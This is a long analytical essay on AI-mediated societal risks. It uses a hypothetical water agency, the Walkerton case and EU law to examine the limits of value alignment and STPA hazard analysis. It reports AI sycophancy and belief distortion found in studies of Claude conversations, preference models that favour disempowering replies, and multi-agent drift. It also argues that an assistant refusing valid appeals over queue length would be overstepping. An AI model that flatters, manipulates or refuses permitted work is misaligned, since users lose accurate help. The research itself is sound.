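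### Who has to act

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave the affected public only minimal to moderate responsibility for most risks. Assigning responsibility this way makes sense when one developer can correct a fault for everyone, such as a model that flatters its users. It is less helpful for aggregate effects, which may depend on thousands of organisations that use AI.

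Classification affects what developers work on. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. This division of work is reasonable only if someone else takes on the structural risks.

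Labels also affect blame. Commenting on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Calling a harm structural suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong, so companies have an interest in describing their problems that way. For example, a platform might argue that competition forces it to promote angry posts, but in the six-month experiment, alternative rankings only slightly reduced the time users spent on the platforms. If that held for a whole platform, the company could change its ranking without waiting for its rivals.

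The law doesn't yet settle who should pay for such harms. Bengio and colleagues explain that harm from AI can be hard to trace to any one design choice, and that developers, companies that build products on their models, organisations that deploy them and users all share responsibility. If the water agency's complaint system leaves out a warning about contaminated water, the model's developer, the supplier and the agency could each blame the others. A contract could prevent some of these disputes by stating who tests the summaries and who reads the original messages.

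Solving some problems requires several organisations to act together. In the penicillin example, neither the software company nor the clinic can make the hospital and the insurer correct their copies. That would take an agreement among them or a rule from a regulator. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warn that regulators often lack the money and expertise to make such rules work.

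## Does value alignment remove these risks?

AI systems that looked after the people who rely on them would need less regulation. Value alignment aims at something like this, and some researchers treat it as the main answer to AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group quoted by Großmann, wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. This implies that development could safely resume afterwards.

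### The case that alignment is enough

Suppose the water agency's systems cared about residents' *considered interests*, meaning what residents would want if they knew the facts and had thought them over. The complaint system would show the manager what its summary left out. The repair system would detect that crews had inspected North more often than South, and would recommend some random inspections. The records system would keep an engineer's doubts along with the conclusion. If AI-written letters began to overwhelm the agency, its systems would alert the staff and help them redesign the complaint form.

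The argument that value alignment removes these risks can also account for the choices people often make and later regret. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that an AI system with a realistic model of how people reason could infer what they would want if they thought harder about their values. Such a system would not keep showing someone gossip just because they clicked on it.

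The case is strong, although it assumes that the system is competent as well as caring. Many failures of perception, evaluation and memory continue because nobody notices them, and a capable system that wanted to help would point them out. There are four main arguments against the case.

### Values that change along the way

An AI system can change the values by which people judge it. The argument has four premises:

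1. What AI systems show people affects what those people come to value.
2. An aligned system is one that does well by people's values.
3. If the values change, whether the system did well can depend on which moment's values count.
4. The values themselves don't settle which moment should count.

If all four are true, "aligned" has no single meaning for a system that influences its users.

Suppose an assistant has to choose what to show a user for two weeks. The user initially values a week of news at 5 and a week of gossip at 4 (the numbers are invented). After one week of gossip, the user values news at 3 and gossip at 8. A second week of gossip doesn't change these values further, and news never changes them.

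| Values that count | News both weeks | Gossip both weeks | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user holds in each week | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Rewards the assistant for changing the user |
| Those the user held at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Also discourages changes the user would have been glad of |
| Those the user holds at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 + 8 = 16 | Ignores what the user originally wanted |

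*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses choices of this kind. In its model, the AI system's actions can change the user's *reward function*, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment, including the three in the table. Each definition either can encourage influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system may do nothing.

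Making the assistant plan less far ahead does not reliably help. An assistant that considered only the coming week would choose news over gossip, by 5 to 4, because gossip's advantage takes two weeks to appear. But clickbait gets a click now and loses trust later, so a system has a reason to avoid it only if it plans further ahead.

The most cautious definition lets a system act only if every set of values the user might come to hold rates the result at least as highly as leaving the user alone. If this user would otherwise read news, gossip fails the test, because the user's original values rate gossip at 8 and news at 10. But the test would also rule out much teaching. Suppose the same numbers applied to pop songs and opera. Someone who valued opera at 4 and, after a week of listening, values it at 8 seems to have learned to enjoy something. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally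 that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable, although the mathematics is identical.

The numbers therefore have to be combined with a separate test of which changes are legitimate. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, an online essay, calls a change illegitimate if the person cannot direct it and correct its course, or if their ability to do so is seriously impeded. In one example, an assistant improves its predictions by narrowing someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. By this test, the switch to gossip might be acceptable if the user understood what the assistant was doing and could easily go back. But it is hard to check whether a user could go back once they no longer want to.

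A commenter on the essay argues that even entirely benevolent companies would have this problem, since they would still have to specify which changes are legitimate. The commenter suggests judging a system by the values people would have had without it. That would favour news in the example, but it would give an assistant no credit for helping someone develop better values than they would have reached alone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that alignment requires knowing why a preference changed. For example, there is more reason to follow a patient's new preference about a treatment if they thought through the evidence than if they were tired and skipped half of it.

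Loyalty to someone's earlier values can also do harm. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people, each with an assistant that keeps a running estimate of their values and draws them towards it. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and so do the values that suit them. In a simplified version with one person and steady change, the person's values lag behind by

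v(α + λ) / (λw)

Here v is the speed of the change, α is the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly its estimate updates, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. At the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120v. If α stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates five times faster (λ = 0.5), the lag falls to 24v.

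Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant as long as it matches their values, so they keep using it even when those shared values no longer suit their circumstances. However, the model uses no human data, and it assumes that a single set of values suits each situation best. The simulated assistants can also only draw people towards their past values. They cannot help people learn what has changed, which is the main benefit that supporters of alignment expect.

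The best reply to the whole argument is that people already cope with this problem. Parents, teachers and friends influence one another's values without a theory of which changes are legitimate, and mostly in ways that everyone accepts. Carroll and colleagues think AI assistants might do the same. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for disclosure, for a way to reverse its effects, and for measures of well-being that don't rely on what people click or buy. This reply makes acceptable assistants seem possible, but someone still has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and users' values alone can't settle that.

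### Approval through a mediated view

People judge an AI system by what they can see of its conduct and results, and both training and oversight depend on these judgements. If the system writes the summaries and records people look at, they may approve of it because of what it left out. The water agency's manager, for example, could be pleased with clear, calm summaries that never mention the brown water.

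Training on people's ratings can make this worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that it can reward responses that flatter, sound authoritative or leave out information.

There is some evidence of this problem in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. (Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which develops Claude.) They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or lead users to hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

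This does not prove that users approved of being harmed, because the tool mostly measured the potential for harm and some people may simply want firm advice. The clearest evidence comes from the few conversations where harm seems to have occurred. In about 50 instances, people sent messages that Claude had drafted, for example to partners or relatives, and many regretted it. In about 50 others, people adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and acted on them. Most still held these beliefs, so they would probably have rated the conversations highly. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but they could detect harm only if the user recognised and mentioned it in the same conversation.

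Supporters of alignment can reply that this argument is about whether people can recognise an aligned system, and that a truly aligned system would volunteer what it had left out. The distinction is fair, but people can't safely rely on a system being aligned if they can't tell whether it is. A well-intentioned system can also be wrong about what matters, and its users' approval would not correct the mistake.

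People therefore need some evidence that has not passed through the system. The water agency could get this with little effort. If one message in 20 mentions brown water, a manager who reads 50 messages chosen at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one that does. Private conversations with a chatbot are harder to check because outsiders can't simply read a sample of them.

### Well-behaved parts and a harmful whole

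Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, but a system's effect on society also depends on how it interacts with people, institutions and other systems. Testing each system alone can therefore miss harms that arise only from these interactions. In Großmann's terms, alignment does not "compose", so developers would have to establish it separately for the single model, the group of models and the society that uses them.

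Großmann cites several experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, the agents used models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Organisations of these agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents did, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. In another, pressure to conform could drive the whole group to the opposite of the opinion each agent held by default. Großmann acknowledges that no experiment established that the agents were perfectly aligned initially, so the results are better evidence about current training than about ideal alignment.

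The argument also shows only that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, not that they are likely to form a bad one. Sometimes the whole is better than its parts. For example, two lawyers arguing opposite sides can give a court a fairer picture than either would alone.

One reply is to align the whole group of systems. Großmann answers that the same problem returns when the group deals with people and institutions whose incentives keep changing. A supporter of alignment could also argue that a system caring about everyone would take the other systems into account. For example, if ten employers used such a system for hiring, it might detect that it was about to reject an applicant for the tenth time and recommend that somebody interview her.

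To do this, the model would need data from all ten employers, who may have good reasons not to share it. It would also have to favor either the applicant or the employer that asked it for the best candidates. The employers could agree to share data and reconsider such applicants, or a law could require them to, but value alignment in the model can't replace such an agreement or law.

### Harms from cost and volume

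Some harms can occur even if nothing is wrong with any AI output. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model would make it easy to overwhelm a public office with appeals or comments. They note that the volume of submissions was a problem before chatbots. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many public-records requests to local election offices that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff time from running elections to finding documents.

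Suppose an office with a long backlog decides 100 appeals in a 40-hour week. Each extra appeal takes 24 minutes, so everyone who files after it waits 24 minutes longer. If the backlog lasts a year and 100 people file each week, that one appeal adds about 2,000 hours to their combined wait. But the appeal is still well worth making for someone who has wrongly lost a benefit, and an assistant that cares about that person should help.

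Publishers can also lose visits even when AI summaries are accurate, and a very good summary may give readers less reason to click through than a poor one.

A considerate assistant could reduce the burden by writing one page instead of ten and advising people against hopeless claims. The office could also use AI to read appeals faster, though sorting errors would then affect whose case gets heard. These measures might be enough in many offices. But an assistant that refused to help with good claims because the queue was long would be rationing a public service without authority, and users could switch to one that didn't refuse.

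Alignment also does not prevent AI from replacing people whose labour gives them influence over companies and governments. It might even speed this up, since employers would presumably give more work to systems they trust.

### Fair procedures, wider definitions and written commitments

Großmann first objects to the concept of alignment itself. He argues that people disagree about which values a system should follow, that it is hard to know what people want or what an action will lead to, and that people's values change. AI systems can cause some of that change, an effect he calls "performative target shift", by analogy with performative prediction.

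An example supports his warning against redefining the target after seeing the results. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. Judged by what anyone knew then, the system would have been aligned. If transformers later caused serious harm, a definition based on results would reclassify it as misaligned decades after it acted. Negligence law avoids this problem because it judges people on what they could have known at the time.

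Großmann is right that alignment requires a standard agreed on beforehand, but people can set one without agreeing on all their values. Most people, whatever their politics, would not want a medical note to list an invented allergy. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow goals like this under restricted conditions. He concludes that alignment is useful but incomplete, and that societies should invest in resilience now instead of waiting for a full solution.

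The philosophers Gabriel and Keeling suggest one way to handle disagreement about values, which is to align AI with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. Shifting the disagreement to the process is still progress, because people often accept a procedure even when they disagree with its outcome, as the losing side in an election usually does.

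The need for legitimate procedures also limits what a caring AI system could do to repair institutions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even a technically correct decision lacks legitimacy if an AI system imposes it without public reasoning and due process. An AI system could draft a better appeals procedure for a benefits office, but legislators or officials would still have to debate and adopt it.

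Another answer is to widen the definition of alignment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) defines it as governing how AI systems influence what people come to want. A system would try to improve people's well-being within limits. For example, it could not create too much conflict between their short-term wants and their deeper values, and they would have to endorse the outcome in retrospect.

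This definition addresses the gossip example, but it is much harder to test whether a system meets it. In Kanwal and Tran's model, a person's preferences and beliefs are hidden, so the system has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. The person also judges the past by the preferences they have at the end, so someone who has come to value gossip at 8 may well endorse the gossip. Kanwal and Tran want separate limits on manipulation, but someone would have to measure manipulation too. Widening the definition until an aligned system can't harm society at all would make alignment sufficient by definition, but nobody could test for it before release.

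Developers' written commitments are easier to test. Anthropic's constitution, for instance, says Claude should foster independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with this standard, which was set in advance.

Training may still fall short of such a commitment. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which scores possible replies during training. Developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. The company also decides what its commitment means and can change it later.

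### Which risks better alignment would reduce

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues group their seven failure modes by how they relate to alignment. Some are independent of alignment, some result from the methods used to achieve it, and its current limits make one worse.

| Relation to alignment | Failure modes | What better alignment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Overloaded offices, content that outpaces checking, citizens' loss of influence | Little, though models could refuse to produce blatant fakes |
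| Caused by alignment methods | A narrower range of ideas, beliefs hardened by agreeable assistants, developers' values in public bodies | Reduce some of the harm, often at a cost |
| Worsened by alignment's limits | Decisions nobody can audit | Make explanations more reliable, but not end trade secrecy or reduce the number of decisions |

The middle category combines different problems. Sycophancy arises when training on approval fails to produce the behavior developers intended, so better alignment should reduce it. But aligning a model more closely with its developer's values would only reproduce those values more faithfully in any ministry that used it. The narrower range of ideas involves a trade-off, because training a model to give safe, helpful replies also discourages unusual ones, and rewarding more variety could make the model less consistent or less safe.

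The clearest gains from better alignment would be in honesty. A better-aligned chatbot would flatter people less and give explanations that matched how it reached its answers. It would also refuse to help someone fake a president's voice, though that person might find another tool. A better-aligned search assistant would tell readers when its sources disagreed, for example about the year a museum opened.

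Honesty could be especially valuable in record-keeping. In the penicillin example, a note-taker that cared about accuracy would have kept the first doctor's doubt about the allergy, and the hospital and the insurer would then have copied both.

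## Methods for analysing the risks

Better alignment would make AI systems do more of what people want. Safety engineers also ask whether a system could hurt someone while doing what people want.

### Requirements and safety

A *system requirement* states what a system must do to satisfy the people it serves. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) classifies value alignment as a system requirement because it concerns what people want from the system. *Safety* means preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment, even when it meets all its requirements.

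Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to speed up, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

Khlaaf argues that well-intentioned specifications also lead to harms nobody foresaw, so someone has to search for those harms however good the intentions were. This is Khlaaf's answer to alignment researchers who might say that a car with good values would look out for other drivers anyway. Developers check alignment by comparing a system's behaviour with intentions or values, whereas engineers doing a *hazard analysis* start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the conditions that could cause them.

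### How STPA works

*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a hazard analysis for systems that combine people, organisations and software. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

1. Name the losses, such as injuries or leaked data, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
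2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who controls what and what feedback they receive.
3. List the *unsafe control actions*. An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. Trace the causes of each unsafe action. Engineers can then write requirements that rule them out.

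A *controller* is any person, organisation or program in charge of something. It receives feedback, forms a picture of the situation (its *process model*) and applies a rule (its *control algorithm*) to choose an action. A person's process model is what they believe about the situation.

Leveson and Thomas use the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to switch off the engines on landing. When its legs unfolded, their sensors gave a false touchdown signal. The software registered a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Nothing had broken. These sensors normally gave such a signal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements.

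The parts of this loop correspond to the three functions of mediation:

| Part of the loop | Function | Mars Polar Lander | Water agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Perception | The touchdown signal | The morning summary of complaints |
| Control algorithm | Evaluation | Switch off the engines after landing | The ranking of repairs |
| Process model | Depends on memory | "The craft has landed" | The manager's belief that a district's water is clean, based partly on its files |

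The last match is looser than the others. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the process model as a set of beliefs formed from feedback and other information. Records are one source of that information, and they matter most when the controller can't observe the process directly.

### STPA for the water agency

Suppose a pipe joint in South leaks next to a drain and lets in dirty water whenever the pressure drops. Over three days, 14 residents write to say their water tastes odd and they won't pay for it.

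- The complaint system has instructions to group messages by what the resident wants. These residents want money off their bills, so the summary lists 14 billing disputes.
- The repair system ranks repairs by cost, pipe age and reported faults. The leak is small and nobody seems to have complained about it, so it ranks near the bottom.
- The records system files each case under the category it already has. When the manager searches for contamination warnings in South, it finds none.

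Residents then fall ill, even though no system has bad values and each has met its requirements. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every part of a control loop is operating properly.

An STPA done beforehand would start from the loss, in this case residents becoming ill or dying. The hazard is that the agency supplies contaminated water without residents knowing. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage. "The complaint system mislabels messages" is one possible cause of the hazard, and starting from it could make analysts overlook others, such as a laboratory that sends its results to the wrong address.

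The control structure might look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Health regulator | Orders the agency to test or to warn residents | The agency's files and test results |
| Operations manager | Sends crews, orders tests, issues warnings | The morning summary, the ranking, the files |
| Repair system | Sets the order of repairs | Costs, pipe ages, the complaint summary |
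| Repair crew | Mends and flushes pipes | Work orders and the state of the pipe |

The table already shows a weakness. Only the crew sees the pipe, and the ranking determines where the crew goes. Everyone else depends on text that has passed through the complaint system.

Next come the unsafe control actions:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The manager does not order a water test after residents report an odd taste |
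| Taken in the wrong circumstances | The manager lowers the pressure in South for other work while the joint is leaking |
| Wrong time or order | The crew flushes the pipe before taking a sample, which washes away the evidence |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agency lifts its advice to boil water before the samples are clean |

The final step is to ask why each action might happen. The manager in the first row may have a good rule, to test the water whenever people complain about its taste, but didn't apply it because the summary, the ranking and the files all made South's water look fine. All three depended on the same decision to label the messages as billing disputes, so together they gave little more protection than one check. Similarly, employers that share a hiring model make the same mistakes.

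The analysis also has to cover orders that are never carried out. Even if the manager had ordered a test, scheduling software might have cancelled the visit because the file listed only a billing dispute.

Three safety requirements follow:

1. Any message that mentions taste, smell, colour or illness must reach the person responsible for water quality within a day, in the resident's own words, whatever else the message is about.
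2. If three such messages come from one neighbourhood within 72 hours, the agency must test the water there, however low the repair ranks.
3. The files must distinguish "tested and clean" from "not tested", and must keep the original messages.

These requirements add work for the agency. If it gets 500 messages a week and 4% mention taste, smell, colour or illness, someone has to read 20 messages a week, and some of the tests will find nothing. The threshold of three messages is a guess that the agency would have to adjust. It also gives little protection to neighbourhoods where people seldom complain, so the agency still needs routine samples.

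The agency can test the first requirement by sending invented complaints through the system and timing how long they take to arrive. Some should be indirect, such as "my tea has been horrible all week", because software that searches for the word "taste" would miss them.

### The Walkerton contamination

A real water utility had similar problems long before chatbots. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from manure into a well in Walkerton, a Canadian town of 4,800 people. More than 2,300 people became ill and seven died. In *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*, Leveson, Daouk and colleagues studied the case using STAMP, the theory behind STPA. STAMP treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts.

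The utility's manager, Stan Koebel, had run another well without chlorination, and he hid a laboratory result that showed *E. coli*. The provincial government argued that he and the utility were solely responsible. Leveson and colleagues found failures throughout the control structure:

- **Feedback:** Ontario had closed its government water-testing laboratories in 1996. The private laboratory that Walkerton used did not know of the guideline on reporting bad results to health officials, and told only Koebel.
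- **Beliefs:** Koebel and his staff thought untreated water was safe and often drank it themselves.
- **Records:** Ministry files showed that the contaminated well was vulnerable, but the files were hard to search and inspectors had no instructions to consult them.
- **Coordination:** A local health inspector read a critical report on the utility in 1998 and filed it, assuming that the ministry would act.

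Koebel received the laboratory result on 17 May, but health officials did not advise people to boil their water until 21 May. An honest manager might therefore have prevented some of the illness despite all the other weaknesses. Hindsight also makes it easy to find a missing safeguard in almost any accident, so the case doesn't prove that an STPA in 1999 would have prevented the deaths, though it does show that controls disappeared one at a time over several years.

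In Walkerton, an AI system that searched the ministry's files might have found the warning about the well, and one that compared reports across the province might have detected that test results had stopped arriving.

### Limits of STPA

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others did, and more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so they have an interest in its success. STPA is a worst-case method that does not estimate probabilities, so an agency that ends up with 80 possible scenarios still has to decide which to spend money on.

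The result also depends on who draws the control structure. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola follows rules that people wrote based on the law and does not learn from data. The researchers started from the city's public register of algorithms and asked for additions from city staff, campaigners and staff from the municipal ombudsman's office, which handles complaints against the city.

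In one resulting scenario, an out-of-date entry in a government database leads Avola to wrongly recommend refusing someone's benefits. The caseworker trusts the software because it "implements the law", and may also know that disagreeing means writing a justification that other staff will check. The applicant's complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If nobody compares complaints across cases, the city never learns that others had the same problem.

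De Troya and colleagues constructed this scenario from interviews and documents and did not find an actual case of it. The study had only eight participants. Two of them, from the ombudsman's office, were sceptical of the mapping exercise because their work concerns how a decision affects a person rather than how a system fits together. One observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

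Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the requirement that safeguards always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities. This requirement is sensible, but compliance is hard to check because developers may not know all of a model's capabilities.

STPA is also less suited to problems that nobody controls. A manager at the water agency can order a test, but no one has similar authority over how much a country's writers borrow from chatbots or how many publishers can survive on fewer visits. Analysts can include laws and markets in the control structure, but there may be no one to carry out the requirements they derive.

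### Comparing other methods

Other methods can estimate how often a problem occurs, how it develops or what causes it:

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Slow effects | People outside the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-mode analysis | A list of parts and how often each fails | A ranked list of failures | Mostly misses them, apart from wear | Mostly misses them |
| System dynamics | Estimates of how quantities affect one another | Possible paths over time | Its main strength | Includes them as groups, not individuals |
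| Simulation with AI agents | A model of each person's behaviour | Patterns that arise from many interactions | Can cover simulated years | Can include them, if the simulated people are realistic |
| Population audit | A broad sample of real outputs or records | How common a fault is | Detects them only if repeated | Misses people who left no record |
| Field experiment | Groups of people assigned at random | The effect of one change | Misses anything slower than the study | Usually misses them |

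**Failure-mode analysis** scores each possible failure of a part on its severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores to get a priority. A pump failure with scores of 6, 3 and 2 out of 10 gets a priority of 36. This works well for pumps because they fail at fairly predictable rates. Software failures come from the design, as Khlaaf explains, so software that mislabels a certain kind of message may do so every time. Even for hardware, the estimates can be wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft batteries whose maker expected one venting incident per 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

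*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "failure-mode analysis" more loosely, for a conceptual study of routes to catastrophe that assigns no scores for frequency or detectability.

**System dynamics** follows quantities that build up or run down. Leveson and colleagues recommend it for showing how safeguards erode, because a control structure describes a system at only one point in time. Suppose the agency's staff read 200 original messages a week when the complaint system is introduced. Each month without an obvious mistake, they read 10% fewer. Suppose also that a contamination problem begins, and each message has a 1% chance of mentioning it.

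| Time since the system arrived | Messages read per week | Chance of seeing a warning that week |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 87% |
| One year | 56 | 43% |
| Two years | 16 | 15% |

The software is as accurate after two years as on the first day, so testing only the software would show no change. The method's weakness is that its results depend on numbers like the 10%, which may be guesses. Analysts can vary these numbers and see which conclusions still hold.

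**Simulation with AI agents** lets researchers test things they could not do to real people, such as giving a whole town one biased adviser for ten years. But if a single language model plays everyone in the town, the simulated people may agree too easily, which was a weakness of the simulation of locked-in beliefs. Researchers can guard against this by first checking that the simulation reproduces the result of a known experiment. For instance, a simulation of the social network X should show that switching the feed algorithm on changes opinions more than switching it off.

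**Population audits** show how common a fault is in real use, as the study of 98,000 claims in Google's AI Overviews did. Rare faults require large samples. If an auditor checks 300 of the agency's files and finds no lost warnings, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of files checked. At 20,000 files a year, that could be about 200 lost warnings. An audit also can't show what people would have done without the system.

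**Field experiments** can show this, because one group goes without the system or uses a different version. Small effects need many participants. The number required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly

n = 16/d²

Here *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.12, like the shift in opinions on X, takes about 1,100 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 18,000, though measuring people's opinions beforehand can considerably reduce the number needed.

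A larger sample does not help if the system also affects the control group. For example, if AI-written appeals slow down a benefits office, everyone waits longer, including people who wrote their own. Comparing people who used AI with people who didn't would then show no difference in waiting times. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly assigning whole towns or offices instead of individuals. But 20 towns in each group may provide little more information than 20 people would, because residents of the same town share the same office and local news.

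### Slow effects of several systems together

Most studies examine one system at a time, but many people use a feed, a search engine and a chatbot every day. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) compares this combined use to pollution, where exposures that seem harmless alone can add up. It proposes measuring how often people use AI systems, for how long, how strongly the systems influence their thinking, how many different systems they use and at what age they start.

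Šucha distinguishes three ways effects could combine. Suppose each of three assistants reduces the time a student spends working things out alone by 2%. If the effects are *additive*, the total reduction is 6%. If they are *synergistic*, it is more than 6%. If there is a *threshold*, nothing noticeable happens until the student uses enough assistants, and then the change is large. Testing each assistant separately would give a fair estimate of the total only if the effects are additive.

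The comparison with pollution has limits because AI systems save people time and help them find information, whereas lead has no benefits for the body. Šucha acknowledges that existing evidence on attention is mostly correlational and that the effects are small to moderate. He also states what would count against his hypotheses. For example, it would weaken the attention hypothesis if long-term studies found no changes beyond the differences people started with.

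### Risk assessments under EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to this group in August 2026, along with the platforms Reddit and Roblox.

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require these companies to identify, analyse and reduce risks from the design and use of their services (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*). The assessment covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public health and the protection of minors. Companies have to repeat it every year and pay outside auditors to check their compliance.

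Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the published assessments and audits as legalistic, long and often hard to understand in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, has built a tool that lets AI assistants search the documents and cite the relevant pages. Some readers will therefore learn about the risks of mediation through another AI system, though the page references make its answers easy to check.

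Regulators also examine the assessments. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the EU as testing them, particularly on children's safety and addictive design. According to Civility Bureau's *Towards Continuous Intelligence on Online Risks* (2026), the Commission and national regulators published their second annual overview of systemic risks in July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission is also evaluating the law, including how platforms handle complaints.

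The EU's AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes how they can comply. A company that signs the code agrees to identify possible systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and report the results to the EU's AI Office. It must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation includes some risks to perception and evaluation, but none of the four covers false or missing records. Companies are also supposed to look for risks beyond these four.

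General-purpose models are hard to assess because people use them for so many things. Khlaaf recommends defining an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Similarly, a model that summarises news well may be unsuitable for sorting complaints about drinking water. The developer can't examine every use, so a water agency using the model this way would need its own assessment.

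Both EU laws mostly assign risk assessment by company or by model. The company X assesses its own platform, and a developer assesses its own model. Neither has to study what happens when a chatbot repeats a misleading post and its answer is then entered in an official file. Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that assessing single systems also leaves out dependence on a few suppliers and the difficulty of replacing them.

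A legal duty to assess risks also doesn't guarantee a useful assessment. The Dutch city's register stated only that staff had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights. When de Troya and colleagues obtained the document, they found no evidence of rights violations. But in answer to a question about how the city measured errors, the document stated that errors were so marginal "that no number can be attached" to them. The city could not have known this without counting them. A member of staff attributed such gaps to a lack of expertise and resources.

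### Missing measurements

Researchers who study summaries mostly check whether the claims are true or supported by the sources. Omissions are much harder to measure, because someone has to read all the original material and decide what the summary should have included. The omission rate matters more for the water agency, because every statement in its morning summary could be true, since the residents really were disputing their bills.

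There seem to be no published figures on how long errors in AI-written records last or how many other files they end up in. Clinics could measure this by checking, a year after correcting a sample of notes, whether the hospital and the insurer still had the old version.

Institutions also rarely publish reports of near misses, such as a warning that the software overlooked but an employee happened to notice. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. But employees may not report them if managers use the reports to assign blame.

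Little is known about how well institutions performed before they adopted AI. If a water agency's clerks used to miss one warning in five, software that misses one in ten is an improvement. The agency can measure the clerks' error rate by having them and the software sort the same messages for a few months, but only while it still employs clerks who know how to do the job.
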